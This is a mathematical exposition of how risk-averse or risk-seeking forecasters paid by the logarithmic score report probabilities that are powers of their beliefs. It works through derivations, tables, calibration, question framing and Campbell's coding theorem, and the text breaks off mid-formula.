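# How exponential utility over a logarithmic score tempers reported probabilities

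## Logarithmic scores, exponential utility and tempered distributions

The logarithmic score rewards a forecaster for the probabilities she states. She gives a probability to each possible outcome and, once the outcome is known, receives the logarithm of the probability she gave it. Suppose she believes that tomorrow will be wet with probability 0.8 and dry with probability 0.2. To get the highest score on average, she should state exactly those probabilities. But suppose she dislikes risk, in that she maximises the expected exponential utility of her score with a risk parameter γ of 1 (both terms are explained below). She should then state two thirds for wet and one third for dry. Her stated odds of two to one are the square root of her private odds of four to one.

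The square root is one case of a general rule. A forecaster of this kind does best by reporting probabilities proportional to a power of her beliefs. The power is below one if she is risk-averse and above one if she is risk-seeking. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, give the formula for yes-or-no events, from which the figure of two thirds follows.

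### The logarithmic score and why it is proper

A forecaster believes outcome x has probability p(x) and reports probability q(x). If x occurs, her score is log q(x), where log is the natural logarithm. The best possible score is zero, which she gets if she reported a probability of 1 for the outcome that occurred. If she reported 0.8 for that outcome, her score is −0.22; if she reported 0.2, it is −1.61; and if she reported zero, it is minus infinity.

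Some reasonable-looking rewards do not encourage honesty. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) considers a forecaster whose reward is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs, rather than the logarithm of that probability. She believes in sun with probability 0.7, cloud with 0.2 and rain with 0.1. Reporting these beliefs earns her 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 on average, but she can raise her average to 0.7 by lying and claiming to be certain of sun.

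A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's belief maximises the expected reward, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Neyman uses "proper" only for the strict version. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) attribute the strict properness of the logarithmic score to Good (1952). They also warn that sign conventions differ, as many authors minimise the penalty −log q(x) instead.

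The proof is short. With finitely many outcomes, the forecaster expects Σ p(x) log p(x) from an honest report and Σ p(x) log q(x) from any other. The shortfall is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to q. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Put t = q(x)/p(x) and sum over the outcomes she thinks possible:

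−D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] ≤ Σ [q(x) − p(x)] ≤ 0.

Equality requires q(x) = p(x) for each of those outcomes, which leaves no probability for the rest, so only the honest report is optimal.

In the weather example, the honest report has an expected score of −0.500 and the two-thirds report has one of −0.544. The divergence is the difference, about 0.044. Bickel (2007) points out in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that the divergence is asymmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Exchanging the two distributions here gives 0.049. Neyman also interprets the divergence as the average loss to a forecaster who honestly believes q when the true probabilities are p.

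Under that second reading, the result also applies to machine learning, where p stands for the true frequencies of the outcomes given the inputs, and q for the probabilities that a model assigns. Minimising the average of −log q(x) over a data set is maximum likelihood estimation. Waghmare and Ziegel show that for any strictly proper rule, the true conditional distribution minimises the expected penalty, but training with limited data or a restricted model may stop at a different distribution.

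### Exponential utility and the certainty equivalent

A utility function converts a score into how much the forecaster values it. Exponential utility has the form

U(s) = (1 − e^(−γs))/γ,

where s is the score and γ is the risk parameter. As γ tends to zero, U(s) tends to s, and the forecaster is risk-neutral: she cares only about the average. For positive γ the curve bends downwards, so that a further loss hurts more the lower her score already is, and she is risk-averse. For negative γ it bends upwards and she is risk-seeking.

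At γ = 1, the utility of a logarithmic score is 1 − 1/q(x). If the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.1, her utility is −9, and if she gave it 0.01, her utility is −99, although the scores themselves are only −2.3 and −4.6. At γ = −1, the utility is q(x) − 1, which is Neyman's linear reward minus 1. The reward that led his forecaster to claim certainty is therefore equivalent to a logarithmic score with a risk-seeking utility applied to it.

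Utilities are awkward to compare with scores, so it helps to convert back. The certainty equivalent of an uncertain score is the sure score that the forecaster values as highly, or, as *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) puts it, the guaranteed amount she would accept instead of taking the risk. For exponential utility it is

CE = −(1/γ) log E[e^(−γs)],

where E is the expectation under her beliefs. Because U always increases with the score, the report with the highest expected utility also has the highest certainty equivalent. Mortensen and Talebi (2025), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, use this same expression, often called the entropic objective, and note that it lies at or below the mean for positive γ and at or above it for negative γ. They add that authors disagree about the sign of the parameter. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte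 Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which credits the objective to Howard and Matheson in 1972, writes it for costs to be minimised, so both minus signs disappear. If the cost is the negative of the score, nothing else changes.

For small γ, the certainty equivalent is roughly the mean minus γ/2 times the variance, an approximation that *RASR* (2022) lists among the properties of the objective. It helps show what the forecaster gains by shading her report from 0.8 to two thirds, which lowers her mean score by 0.044 but cuts the variance from 0.307 to 0.077. Her exact certainty equivalent rises from −0.693 to −0.588. The value for the honest report, −0.693, equals log(1/2), the score she could have guaranteed by reporting even odds, so at γ = 1 she values an honest report no more highly than a report of complete ignorance.

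The phrase "risk attitude" can describe a person's preferences, as it does for the human experts discussed by Bickel and by Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller. It can also describe just the form of a training objective, as in the reinforcement-learning method of *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) or the loss function of *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026), where γ is a setting and doesn't represent anyone's preferences.

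### Why properness does not survive a curved utility

Strict properness concerns expected reward and, as Bickel observes, implicitly assumes that the forecaster's utility is linear in her score. The proof above therefore does not apply to a forecaster who maximises the expectation of U(log q) for a nonlinear U.

Suppose the forecaster starts from her honest report of 0.8 for wet and moves a small probability ε from wet to dry. Her score falls by about ε/0.8 if the day is wet, which has probability 0.8, and rises by about ε/0.2 if it is dry, which has probability 0.2. The expected loss and expected gain are both about ε, so they cancel and a risk-neutral forecaster has no reason to change her report.

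A risk-averse forecaster weighs each change in her score by the slope of her utility at that score. The slope is e^(−γs), or 1/q(x) when γ = 1. At the honest report it is 1.25 on a wet day and 5 on a dry one. If she moves a small probability ε from wet to dry, she therefore loses 1.25ε of expected utility from wet days and gains 5ε from dry ones. She keeps shifting probability until the marginal loss and gain are equal, which happens when she reports a two-thirds probability of a wet day.

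Bickel thinks the risk-averse forecaster is not necessarily being dishonest, because her report is rational and choosing it is a decision as well as a probability assessment. Meteorologists use the more neutral word "hedge". Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) define a hedge as a forecast that differs from the forecaster's true belief, and they count hedging as beneficial when it improves the long-run average score. No hedge is beneficial in that sense under a strictly proper rule, but the risk-averse forecaster accepts a lower average score to reduce its variation.

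### Adding to the score and multiplying it

Forecasters usually receive points or money equal to a + b log q(x), with b positive, rather than the raw logarithm. Neither a nor b affects a risk-neutral forecaster's optimal report, because a positive linear transformation of a proper rule is still proper. Under exponential utility, b affects the optimal report but a still doesn't.

Adding a constant a, the same for every outcome, to the score multiplies E[e^(−γs)] by e^(−γa). This adds exactly a to the certainty equivalent of every report, so the ranking of reports doesn't change. Only exponential utility and its linear limit have this property, because their absolute risk aversion is constant. For exponential utility, the curvature relative to the slope, −U″/U′, equals γ at every score. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that if absolute risk aversion rises or falls with wealth, even a flat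 bonus changes the best report.

Now multiply every score by b. The certainty equivalent becomes

−(1/γ) log E[e^(−γbs)] = b × { −(1/(γb)) log E[e^(−(γb)s)] }.

The expression in braces is the certainty equivalent of the original score for someone whose risk parameter is γb. The factor b in front doesn't affect the ranking, so multiplying rewards by b has the same effect on the report as multiplying γ by b. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) counts this dependence on the scale of rewards among the drawbacks of the entropic objective. Because of it, a value of γ is meaningless without its units. Here γ is measured per natural unit of logarithmic score, so a forecaster with a parameter of 1 per unit of a base-2 score has a γ of 1.44.

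Bickel describes a Stanford midterm on which students assigned probabilities to four possible answers to each of 15 questions. He scales the logarithmic score so that certainty in the right answer earns 100/15 points and a uniform guess earns none, which makes b about 4.8 points. For a student whose risk parameter is 0.1 per point, γ is about 0.48 and the power in her best report is about 0.68. If the instructor doubles the points for each question, γ also doubles and the power drops to about 0.51. A 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson, which Bickel recounts, gives some support for an effect of this kind. They found that the choice between logarithmic, quadratic and spherical scoring made little difference to their subjects' reports, but a steeper scale tended to lower the probability that subjects gave to the most likely statement. Risk aversion would produce that pattern, though the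 pattern alone doesn't show that the subjects had exponential utility.

### Tempered distributions

Raise every probability in p to a power α and divide by the total, so that the results sum to one again:

q(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(y)^α.

The result is a tempered distribution, also called an escort or tilted distribution. The temperature T is the reciprocal of the exponent α. An exponent below one, or equivalently a temperature above one, flattens the distribution, while an exponent above one sharpens it. As α tends to zero, all outcomes with nonzero probability become equally likely. As α tends to infinity, the probability concentrates on the most likely outcome. For the forecaster with exponential utility, α = 1/(1+γ) and T = 1+γ, provided γ > −1.

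Tempering acts on ratios. If one outcome was r times as likely as another before, it is r^α times as likely afterwards. With a yes-or-no event there is only one ratio to follow, the odds p/(1−p), and taking logarithms gives

log [q/(1−q)] = α log [p/(1−p)].

So tempering multiplies the log-odds by α. In the weather example the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.69. The same exponent moves some beliefs much further than others:

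| γ | α | T | Report for belief 0.6 | Report for belief 0.8 | Report for belief 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.692 | 0.941 | 0.9999 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.551 | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.525 | 0.586 | 0.759 |

With three or more outcomes, flattening a distribution can move a probability past the uniform value. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give an example with beliefs of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65 and γ = 1. The best report gives the first outcome a probability of about 0.347, which moves it from below one third to above it. The ratio of any larger probability to a smaller one still shrinks, but the most likely outcome loses probability to the other two, and the first outcome gains enough to pass one third.

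### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 80 per cent of the time. A forecaster is underconfident if her probabilities are too close to 50 per cent, as when events she gives a probability of two thirds happen four times in five, and overconfident if they are too extreme.

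Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast good. Someone who states the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but gives no information about whether rain is more or less likely than usual tomorrow. *Calibeating*, a 2022 paper on improving existing forecasts, therefore defines a log-calibration score and a log-refinement score alongside the logarithmic score. These use Kullback–Leibler divergences where the corresponding quantities for quadratic scoring use squared distances.

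If the forecaster's beliefs are calibrated, tempering with an exponent below one makes her reports underconfident, and an exponent above one makes them overconfident. But calibrated reports don't imply calibrated beliefs. Suppose a forecaster with γ = 1 believes 0.8 about events that happen two thirds of the time. Her beliefs are overconfident, but she reports two thirds, so her reports are calibrated. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller suspect that players in laboratory games who were asked to predict one another's moves may similarly have overreacted to new information, with risk aversion hiding part of the overreaction.

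## The optimal report is a power of the belief

The weather forecaster with γ = 1 reports two thirds because shifting any more probability toward dry would lose her as much expected utility on wet days as it gained her on dry ones. The same balancing gives the power law exactly for any finite number of outcomes and any risk parameter above −1. At −1 and below, the balancing fails and the forecaster reports one outcome as certain.

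### The derivation

Let p_i be her belief in outcome i and q_i her report. If outcome i occurs, her score is log q_i. Since e^(−γ log q) equals q^(−γ), her utility is then (1 − q_i^(−γ))/γ. So her problem is to maximise

Σ p_i (1 − q_i^(−γ))/γ, subject to Σ q_i = 1.

The derivative of the i-th term with respect to q_i is p_i q_i^(−(1+γ)). This is the expected utility she gains per unit of extra probability on outcome i. The extra has to come from some other outcome, and at her best report no such transfer helps. The derivative must therefore have the same value, call it λ, for every outcome she thinks possible:

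p_i q_i^(−(1+γ)) = λ.

Solving for the report gives q_i = (p_i/λ)^(1/(1+γ)). Since λ is common to all outcomes, q_i is proportional to p_i^(1/(1+γ)), and the requirement that the reports sum to one fixes the constant:

q_i = p_i^α / Σ p_j^α, with α = 1/(1+γ).

For the weather forecaster, the two derivatives are 0.8/(2/3)² and 0.2/(1/3)², which both equal 1.8. At γ = 0 the condition becomes p_i = λq_i, and *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups* uses this to prove that a risk-neutral player reports truthfully. An outcome the forecaster thinks impossible adds nothing to her expected utility, so she would waste any probability she put on it, and the formula gives it zero.

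Equal derivatives only identify a stationary point, which might be a minimum. The second derivative of the i-th term is

−(1+γ) p_i q_i^(−γ−2),

and its sign depends only on 1 + γ. If γ exceeds −1 it is negative for every positive q_i. The objective is then strictly concave, and a strictly concave function has at most one maximum over the set of probability distributions, so the power report beats every other. The maximum is also interior. As q_i falls towards zero the first derivative grows without bound, so it always pays to give a possible outcome at least a little probability.

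This covers even some risk-seekers, whose utility is convex in the score, because the score is a concave function of the report. For γ between −1 and 0, the logarithm's concavity outweighs the utility's convexity. At γ = −0.5, for example, the utility of giving probability q to what happens is 2√q − 2, which is concave in q.

For a belief of 0.8 in a wet day, the formula gives these reports and scores:

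| γ | α | Report for wet | Score if wet | Score if dry | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.535 | −0.626 | −0.765 | −0.654 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.586 | −0.535 | −0.881 | −0.604 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | −0.405 | −1.099 | −0.544 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.800 | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.500 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.941 | −0.061 | −2.833 | −0.615 |
| −0.75 | 4 | 0.996 | −0.004 | −5.549 | −1.113 |

The averages use her own belief as the weights. Sharpening her report lowers her average score more than flattening it does. Halving her log-odds lowers the average by 0.044, and doubling them lowers it by 0.115. Flattening can lower the average only so far, because even the uniform report guarantees a score of −0.693, but sharpening can lower it without limit.

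### Risk-seekers and the score of minus infinity

Neyman recommends the logarithmic score for distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because it heavily penalizes a forecaster who dismisses an event that then happens. If the forecaster reported a probability of zero for that event, the score is minus infinity. For a risk-neutral or risk-averse forecaster, the utility is then also minus infinity, and no possible gain elsewhere can make up for it.

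A risk-seeker's utility has a lower bound. When γ is negative, e^(−γs) tends to zero as the score s falls, so the utility tends to 1/γ, which is −2 at γ = −0.5. With that γ, her utility is −1.8 if she reports one per cent for the outcome that occurs. Reporting zero instead lowers her utility by only 0.2, the same amount as reporting 81 per cent instead of certainty.

She still doesn't report zero, provided γ is above −1. Suppose she believes that an outcome has one chance in a thousand. If she moves a small probability ε onto it, her expected gain is 0.001 × 2√ε and her expected loss is about 0.999ε. The gain exceeds the loss when ε is small enough, and her best choice of ε is about one in a million. Her reports still distinguish very unlikely outcomes from extremely unlikely ones, but a reader who treated the reports as her beliefs would badly underestimate both probabilities.

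### The collapse at γ = −1

At γ = −1 the objective is Σ p_i q_i minus a constant, which is the linear reward under which Neyman's forecaster claimed to be certain of sun. The sum is an average of her beliefs weighted by her reports, so it can't exceed her largest belief. She reaches that maximum by putting all her probability on the most likely outcome. The marginal gain from adding probability to outcome i is now p_i, whatever she has already reported, so there is no longer an infinite slope at zero to keep her from reporting zero for unlikely outcomes.

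When γ is below −1, the optimal report is still certainty in the likeliest outcome. With k = −γ > 1, she maximises Σ p_i q_i^k. Because q^k never exceeds q for a probability q, this sum is at most Σ p_i q_i, which is at most the largest p_i. Reporting certainty in the likeliest outcome attains that bound.

The power formula still returns a report here, but it is the worst one possible. At γ = −2 the exponent is −1, so a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 0.8 would report 0.2. This report satisfies the first-order condition, but the second derivative has changed sign, so it is a minimum rather than a maximum. The expected value of q² is 0.16 there, compared with 0.52 for the honest report and 0.80 for reporting that rain is certain.

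Published treatments don't always guard against this. Karimi and Dimitrov, in *On the Road to Making Science of “Art”*, study risk-averse and risk-seeking traders in prediction markets for yes-or-no events. They derive the optimal report from a first-order condition, and their proof takes the optimum to be interior for concave and convex utilities alike. With the logarithmic score, exponential utility and an even starting forecast, their condition reduces to

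(1−p)/p = [(1−q)/q]^(1+γ).

At γ = −1 the right-hand side is 1 for every report, so the equation has no solution unless the belief is exactly one half. The condition is sound for risk-averse and mildly risk-seeking traders, but for strongly risk-seeking traders it needs a separate check of the endpoints.

When outcomes tie for most likely, the best reports differ above, at and below γ = −1. Take beliefs of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Just above −1 the best report is unique and gives the first two outcomes nearly one half each. At −1 any division of the whole probability between those two is equally good, since each unit adds 0.4 to the expected q on either outcome. Below −1 it is better to put all the probability on one of them. At γ = −2, for example, an even split has an expected q² of 0.2, while certainty in either one has 0.4, so she has two best reports. If her belief is uniform, every report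 is optimal at exactly −1.

As γ approaches −1, a report loses the most information when the forecaster thinks the outcomes are almost equally likely. With a belief of 0.51, she reports 0.520 at γ = −0.5, 0.599 at −0.9 and 0.982 at −0.99. At −1 she reports 1, as she would with a belief of 0.8, so a reader can learn only which outcome she thinks is most likely.

### Very large risk aversion

As γ grows, the exponent goes to zero and the report approaches the uniform distribution over the outcomes she thinks possible. This happens because her certainty equivalent converges to the worst payment that has positive probability, as Liu and Saona (2026) note for bounded payments in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. The uniform report maximizes that worst payment. If she thinks n outcomes are possible, it guarantees a score of log(1/n), and any other report scores lower on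 at least one of them.

Her belief then has very little effect on her report, as long as she rules nothing out. With two outcomes, a forecaster with γ = 99 who thinks one of them has a one in a million chance reports a probability of about 0.466 for it. No finite γ moves her report all the way to one half, though. When the exponent α is small, her report is roughly 1/2 plus α/4 times her log-odds, so its distance from one half shrinks in proportion to 1/(1+γ).

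### Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's results

For a yes-or-no event and a payment of a + b log q, Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give the report in closed form:

q = 1 / { 1 + [(1−p)/p]^(1/(1+cb)) },

where c is the forecaster's risk aversion per unit of payment, so that γ = cb.

How far real people would shade their reports depends on c as well as b. Karimi and Dimitrov use a range for c of roughly 0.0002 to 0.046 per dollar for gambles of up to 100 dollars, taken from Babcock and colleagues (1993). If a forecaster believes the probability is 0.8 and b is 10 dollars, she reports between 0.7996, at the lowest c, and 0.721, at the highest. If b is 100 dollars, the range is 0.796 to 0.561. The least risk-averse forecaster is still nearly honest, but the most risk-averse one reports little more than that the event is more likely than not.

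Their general result covers any increasing, concave and sufficiently smooth utility u, and any strictly proper score s that meets some regularity conditions, which the logarithmic, quadratic and spherical rules all do. The optimal report satisfies

q_i = p_i u′(s_i(q)) / Σ p_j u′(s_j(q)).

The proof starts from the risk-averse forecaster's first-order condition, which has the same form as a risk-neutral forecaster's except that the marginal utility u′(s_i(q)) multiplies each belief p_i. When rescaled to sum to one, these products form a probability distribution. A risk-neutral forecaster who held that distribution as her belief would satisfy the same condition, so she would report q. But under a strictly proper score a risk-neutral forecaster reports what she believes, so the rescaled products must equal q.

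So the report is what a risk-neutral person would believe after giving extra weight to the outcomes in which the forecaster scores low. In the weather example at γ = 1, the marginal utilities at the optimum are 1.5 on a wet day and 3 on a dry one. Multiplying them by the believed probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, gives 1.2 and 0.6, so the reported probabilities are in the ratio two to one. The equation usually defines q only implicitly, because q appears on both sides. But with the logarithmic score and exponential utility, u′(log q_i) is q_i^(−γ), and collecting the powers of q_i gives the power law.

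Their theorem on ratios follows quickly. If p_i is greater than p_j, then

p_i/p_j > q_i/q_j > 1.

The forecaster never reverses the order of two outcomes, but she always understates how much likelier one is than the other. She does so because the outcome with the larger report earns the higher score, where a concave utility has lower marginal utility. If she reversed the order, the likelier outcome would have the smaller report and therefore the larger marginal utility. The equation would then give it the larger report, which is a contradiction. The uniform belief is the only one with no zeros that she reports truthfully.

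### Does the report move towards the uniform distribution?

Liu and Saona sum up the 2012 paper by saying that risk-averse forecasters tend to shade their reports towards the uniform distribution. This is true for a yes-or-no event, where the report lies strictly between the belief and one half and gets closer to one half as risk aversion rises. With three outcomes, a reported probability can move past its uniform value of one third. In Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's example with beliefs of 0.65, 0.30 and 0.05, the middle probability rises above one third at γ = 1. The table shows how the report changes as γ increases.

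| γ | Likeliest | Middle | Least likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.347 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.455 | 0.352 | 0.193 |
| 9 | 0.370 | 0.343 | 0.287 |
| 99 | 0.337 | 0.334 | 0.329 |

The middle probability peaks at about 0.352 when γ is near 2 and then falls, so more risk aversion doesn't always move a given probability in the same direction. At γ = 1 it overshoots one third but is still closer to it than it began, so the phrase is arguably acceptable in this case. The phrase is harder to defend for beliefs of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, where the middle probability starts above one third and rises to 0.372 at γ = 1.

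The ratio q_i/p_i is p_i^(α−1)/Z, where Z is the sum Σ p_j^α. For a risk-averse forecaster, this ratio is above one exactly when p_i is below the threshold Z^(−1/(1−α)). In the last example the threshold is about 0.396, so every outcome with a smaller belief gains probability, including the one at 0.35. The threshold is never below the uniform value 1/n. With three or more outcomes, a belief can lie between 1/n and the threshold, and the reported probability is then further from 1/n than the belief is. This cannot happen with two outcomes, because the larger belief is above the threshold unless both are one half.

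The phrase is accurate as a description of the whole distribution. When the outcomes are ordered from most to least likely and their probabilities are added from the top, the sums move towards their uniform values. In the table's example, the top outcome falls from 0.650 to 0.511 at γ = 1, towards one third, and the top two together fall from 0.950 to 0.858, towards two thirds. This holds for every belief, because compressing the ratios always moves probability from the top of the order to the bottom. In *A note on proper scoring rules and risk aversion*, the journal version of the work, Plagborg-Møller (2012) avoids the problem by writing that the ratios of the reported probabilities are shaded towards 1.

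Suppose a project has three possible results and pays the same amount in the first two and nothing in the third. Forecaster A thinks all three are equally likely, so she believes the project pays with probability 0.667. Forecaster B gives the first result probability 0.68, the second zero and the third 0.32, so she believes it pays with probability 0.68. If both have γ = 1 and receive the logarithmic score, A reports her belief, but B reports 0.593, 0 and 0.407. A firm that takes these reports at face value will prefer the project as A describes it, with a 0.667 chance of payment, to the project as B describes it, with a 0.593 chance, even though B is slightly more optimistic.

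Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that such a reversal is possible for every score and utility their theorem covers. A firm that relies on risk-averse forecasters may therefore go ahead on the gloomier assessment and hold back on the brighter one, rather than merely being too cautious. This can't happen with only two possible outcomes, because a higher belief then always produces a higher report.

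### How the question groups the outcomes

If a risk-neutral forecaster reports one third for each of three outcomes, she also reports two thirds for "not the first". A risk-averse forecaster's reports may not add up this way. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller consider a risk-averse forecaster with a uniform belief over three outcomes. When asked about all three, she truthfully reports one third for each. When asked only "1 or not 1", she believes the probabilities are one third and two thirds but moves her reports toward one half. At γ = 1 she reports 0.414 for outcome 1.

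They pair this with a forecaster whose beliefs are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Asked "1 or not 1", she truthfully reports one half. Asked about all three outcomes, she distorts, and at γ = 1 her report for outcome 1 is again 0.414, exactly 1/(1+√2) in both cases. So even when γ is known to be 1, a report of 0.414 can mean a belief of one third when the question has two outcomes, or one half when it has three. Recovering her belief requires knowing what the alternatives were and what she reported for them, as well as how risk-averse she is.

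Under the power law, an outcome with belief p contributes p^α to the sum. If it is split into m equally likely parts, they contribute m(p/m)^α in total, which is m^(1−α) times as much. At γ = 1 this factor is √m. For example, if the weather question divides "dry" into four equally likely kinds of dry day, each with a belief of 0.05, the four together contribute as much as "wet" does. The forecaster then reports 0.5 for wet, although she still believes in rain with probability 0.8. For a risk-seeker the effect is reversed, and at γ = −0.5 the same division raises her report for wet from 0.941 to 0.985.

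Splitting outcomes does no harm if every outcome is split in the same way. If the question also asked how a fair coin would land, each kind of weather would divide into two equally likely parts, every contribution would grow by the same factor, and the reported totals for wet and dry would not change. The harm comes from splitting some outcomes more finely than others, which people do all the time when they write lists of answer options.

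Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller conclude that, without further assumptions, neither coarse nor fine questions are systematically better. Their two examples support this, since each forecaster is honest under the version of the question that distorts the other's report. They also propose that, with some restrictions on utility, experiments could test whether reports add up to more or less than they should. The power law predicts that a risk-averse forecaster gives an event more total probability when the question spells out the ways it could happen.

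### Other utilities and other scores

The compression of ratios survives a change of utility or of score, within the conditions of the theorem. The exact power generally doesn't.

A different utility over the logarithmic score, U(s) = s − e^(−s), mixes the risk-neutral utility and the γ = 1 utility in equal parts. The general equation becomes q_i ∝ p_i(1 + 1/q_i), which must be solved numerically. The table shows the resulting reports, along with those for exponential utility over the quadratic score 2q_i − Σ q_j². The numbers in brackets are the exponents that would have produced each report from that belief.

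| Utility and score | Belief 0.6 | Belief 0.8 | Belief 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 1; logarithmic | 0.551 (0.50) | 0.667 (0.50) | 0.909 (0.50) |
| Equal mixture; logarithmic | 0.560 (0.60) | 0.695 (0.59) | 0.930 (0.56) |
| Exponential, parameter 1; quadratic | 0.551 (0.50) | 0.670 (0.51) | 0.944 (0.61) |

Only the first row has a single exponent. The mixture makes the forecaster more risk-averse when her score is low. As her belief becomes more extreme, a surprise would lower her score more, so the exponent falls.

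With three or more outcomes, exponential utility is the only utility function that gives the same power for every belief. If the report is always proportional to p^(1/(1+γ)), the general equation implies that the product u′(log q) × q^γ is equal at any two probabilities that can occur in the same report. Any two probabilities between zero and one can each occur in a report with some third, very small probability, so the product is the same everywhere. Therefore u′(s) is proportional to e^(−γs), which is exponential utility. Some other utility functions also work for yes-or-no questions, because the product only has to be equal at q and 1−q.

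The quadratic score produces its pattern for another reason. With two outcomes, the general equation reduces to

log[q/(1−q)] + 2γ(2q−1) = log[p/(1−p)],

with γ now measured per unit of quadratic score. The second term on the left is never larger than 2γ. Risk aversion can therefore take only a limited amount off the log-odds, however strong the belief, while under the logarithmic score it takes off a fixed fraction. Very confident forecasters come through the quadratic score with less damage.

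This equation also qualifies an example of Liu and Saona's, in which an analyst believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75. She reports a probability q and receives 100[1 − (q − x)²], where x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An honest report pays 93.75 or 43.75, with a mean of 81.25, while a report of one half pays 75 for sure. Liu and Saona say that an analyst who is risk-averse enough will prefer to report one half. With exponential utility, she does prefer it to the honest report once her risk aversion exceeds about 0.023 per unit of payment, but it is never her best report. At a risk aversion of 0.03, for example, she does better still by reporting about 0.61.

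Distortions can be compared across scores only on a common scale, so Bickel rescales every rule as he did the Stanford exam scores, giving the same points for certainty and none for a uniform guess. For two outcomes, this multiplies the logarithmic score by 1.44 and the quadratic score by 2. A person who reports 0.667 for a belief of 0.8 under the rescaled logarithmic rule reports 0.644 under the rescaled quadratic rule. For a belief of 0.99, that person's reports under the two rules are almost the same, 0.909 and 0.910. This fits Bickel's finding that, in many situations, exponential utility affects the logarithmic score the least.

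Bickel also considers most of the deviations minor, but their size depends on how curved the assumed utility is. He cites a calculation by Murphy and Winkler (1971) with quadratic utility and quadratic scoring, in which a person whose belief is 0.9 reports about 0.64.

Risk aversion can even lead a forecaster to report truthfully under an improper rule. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller point out that a forecaster with logarithmic utility will do so under the linear rule, which pays her the probability she gave to the actual outcome. Her utility is then log q, so she behaves like a risk-neutral forecaster under the logarithmic score. They also discuss an experiment by Palfrey and Wang (2009), who asked people to predict moves in a game under logarithmic, quadratic and linear payments and found that reports were most dispersed under the linear rule. This is the expected direction, since risk-neutral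 subjects should report only certainties under that rule. But the result could come either from subjects sharpening moderate beliefs or from risk-averse subjects honestly reporting dispersed ones.

The effect of the payment scale also depends on the utility. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller show that scaling every payment leaves the report unchanged under constant relative risk aversion, where the forecaster cares about proportional changes in wealth. But this utility requires positive payments, and payments from the logarithmic score may not be positive unless the rules forbid very low reports.

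Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, offer a way to see why the logarithmic score and exponential utility fit together so well. They show that a risk-averse forecaster with exponential utility chooses the report q that minimises

V(q) + (1/γ) D(q‖p).

Here V(q) is the score a risk-neutral forecaster would expect if she believed q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the usual scores, V is lowest at the uniform distribution and D is lowest at the belief, so the report is a compromise between the two. As γ falls to zero, the divergence term dominates and the report approaches the belief.

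For the logarithmic score V(q) is Σ q_i log q_i, and the divergence is made of the same kind of term. Setting the derivatives equal across outcomes gives (1 + 1/γ) log q_i = (1/γ) log p_i plus a constant, which is the power law again. For the quadratic score V(q) is Σ q_i², and the same step gives

log q_i + 2γq_i = log p_i + constant.

Now q_i appears both inside and outside a logarithm, so no fixed power of the belief can solve the equation.

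## Two equivalent problems: costly long codewords and a worst-case belief

The power law also solves a problem in data compression that Campbell posed in 1965. A binary code replaces each symbol of a message with a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and saves space by giving common symbols short codewords. The codewords can't all be short. If a decoder is to recover every message without ambiguity, the lengths l(x) must satisfy

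Σ 2^(−l(x)) ≤ 1.

Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy this condition are the codeword lengths of some decodable code. Kraft and McMillan proved both facts, and *Are Guessing, Source Coding, and Tasks Partitioning Birds of a Feather?* (Kumar, Sunny and colleagues, 2020) bases its account of Campbell's problem on them.

A designer who shortens one codeword must eventually lengthen another, just as a forecaster who raises one probability must lower another. Let q(x) = 2^(−l(x)), where l(x) is the length of the codeword for x. If the code has no room for another codeword, the values of q(x) sum to one, so q is a probability distribution and l(x) = −log₂ q(x). The length of a codeword is therefore a logarithmic score with its sign reversed, in bits. A symbol with a one-bit codeword has a reported probability of 1/2, and one with a three-bit codeword has 1/8.

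### Campbell's theorem

A designer who wants the shortest average length has the risk-neutral forecaster's problem. Her ideal lengths are −log₂ p(x), and their average is the Shannon entropy −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). Campbell instead let the cost of a codeword grow exponentially with its length. His designer minimises

(1/γ) log₂ E[2^(γ l(x))].

Since 2^(γ l(x)) equals q(x)^(−γ), this is the forecaster's certainty equivalent in bits, with its sign reversed. Both problems have the same γ because the lengths and the exponential both use base 2.

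Campbell proved that no decodable code can have a cost below the Rényi entropy of order α = 1/(1+γ). This entropy is

H_α(p) = (1/(1−α)) log Σ p(x)^α,

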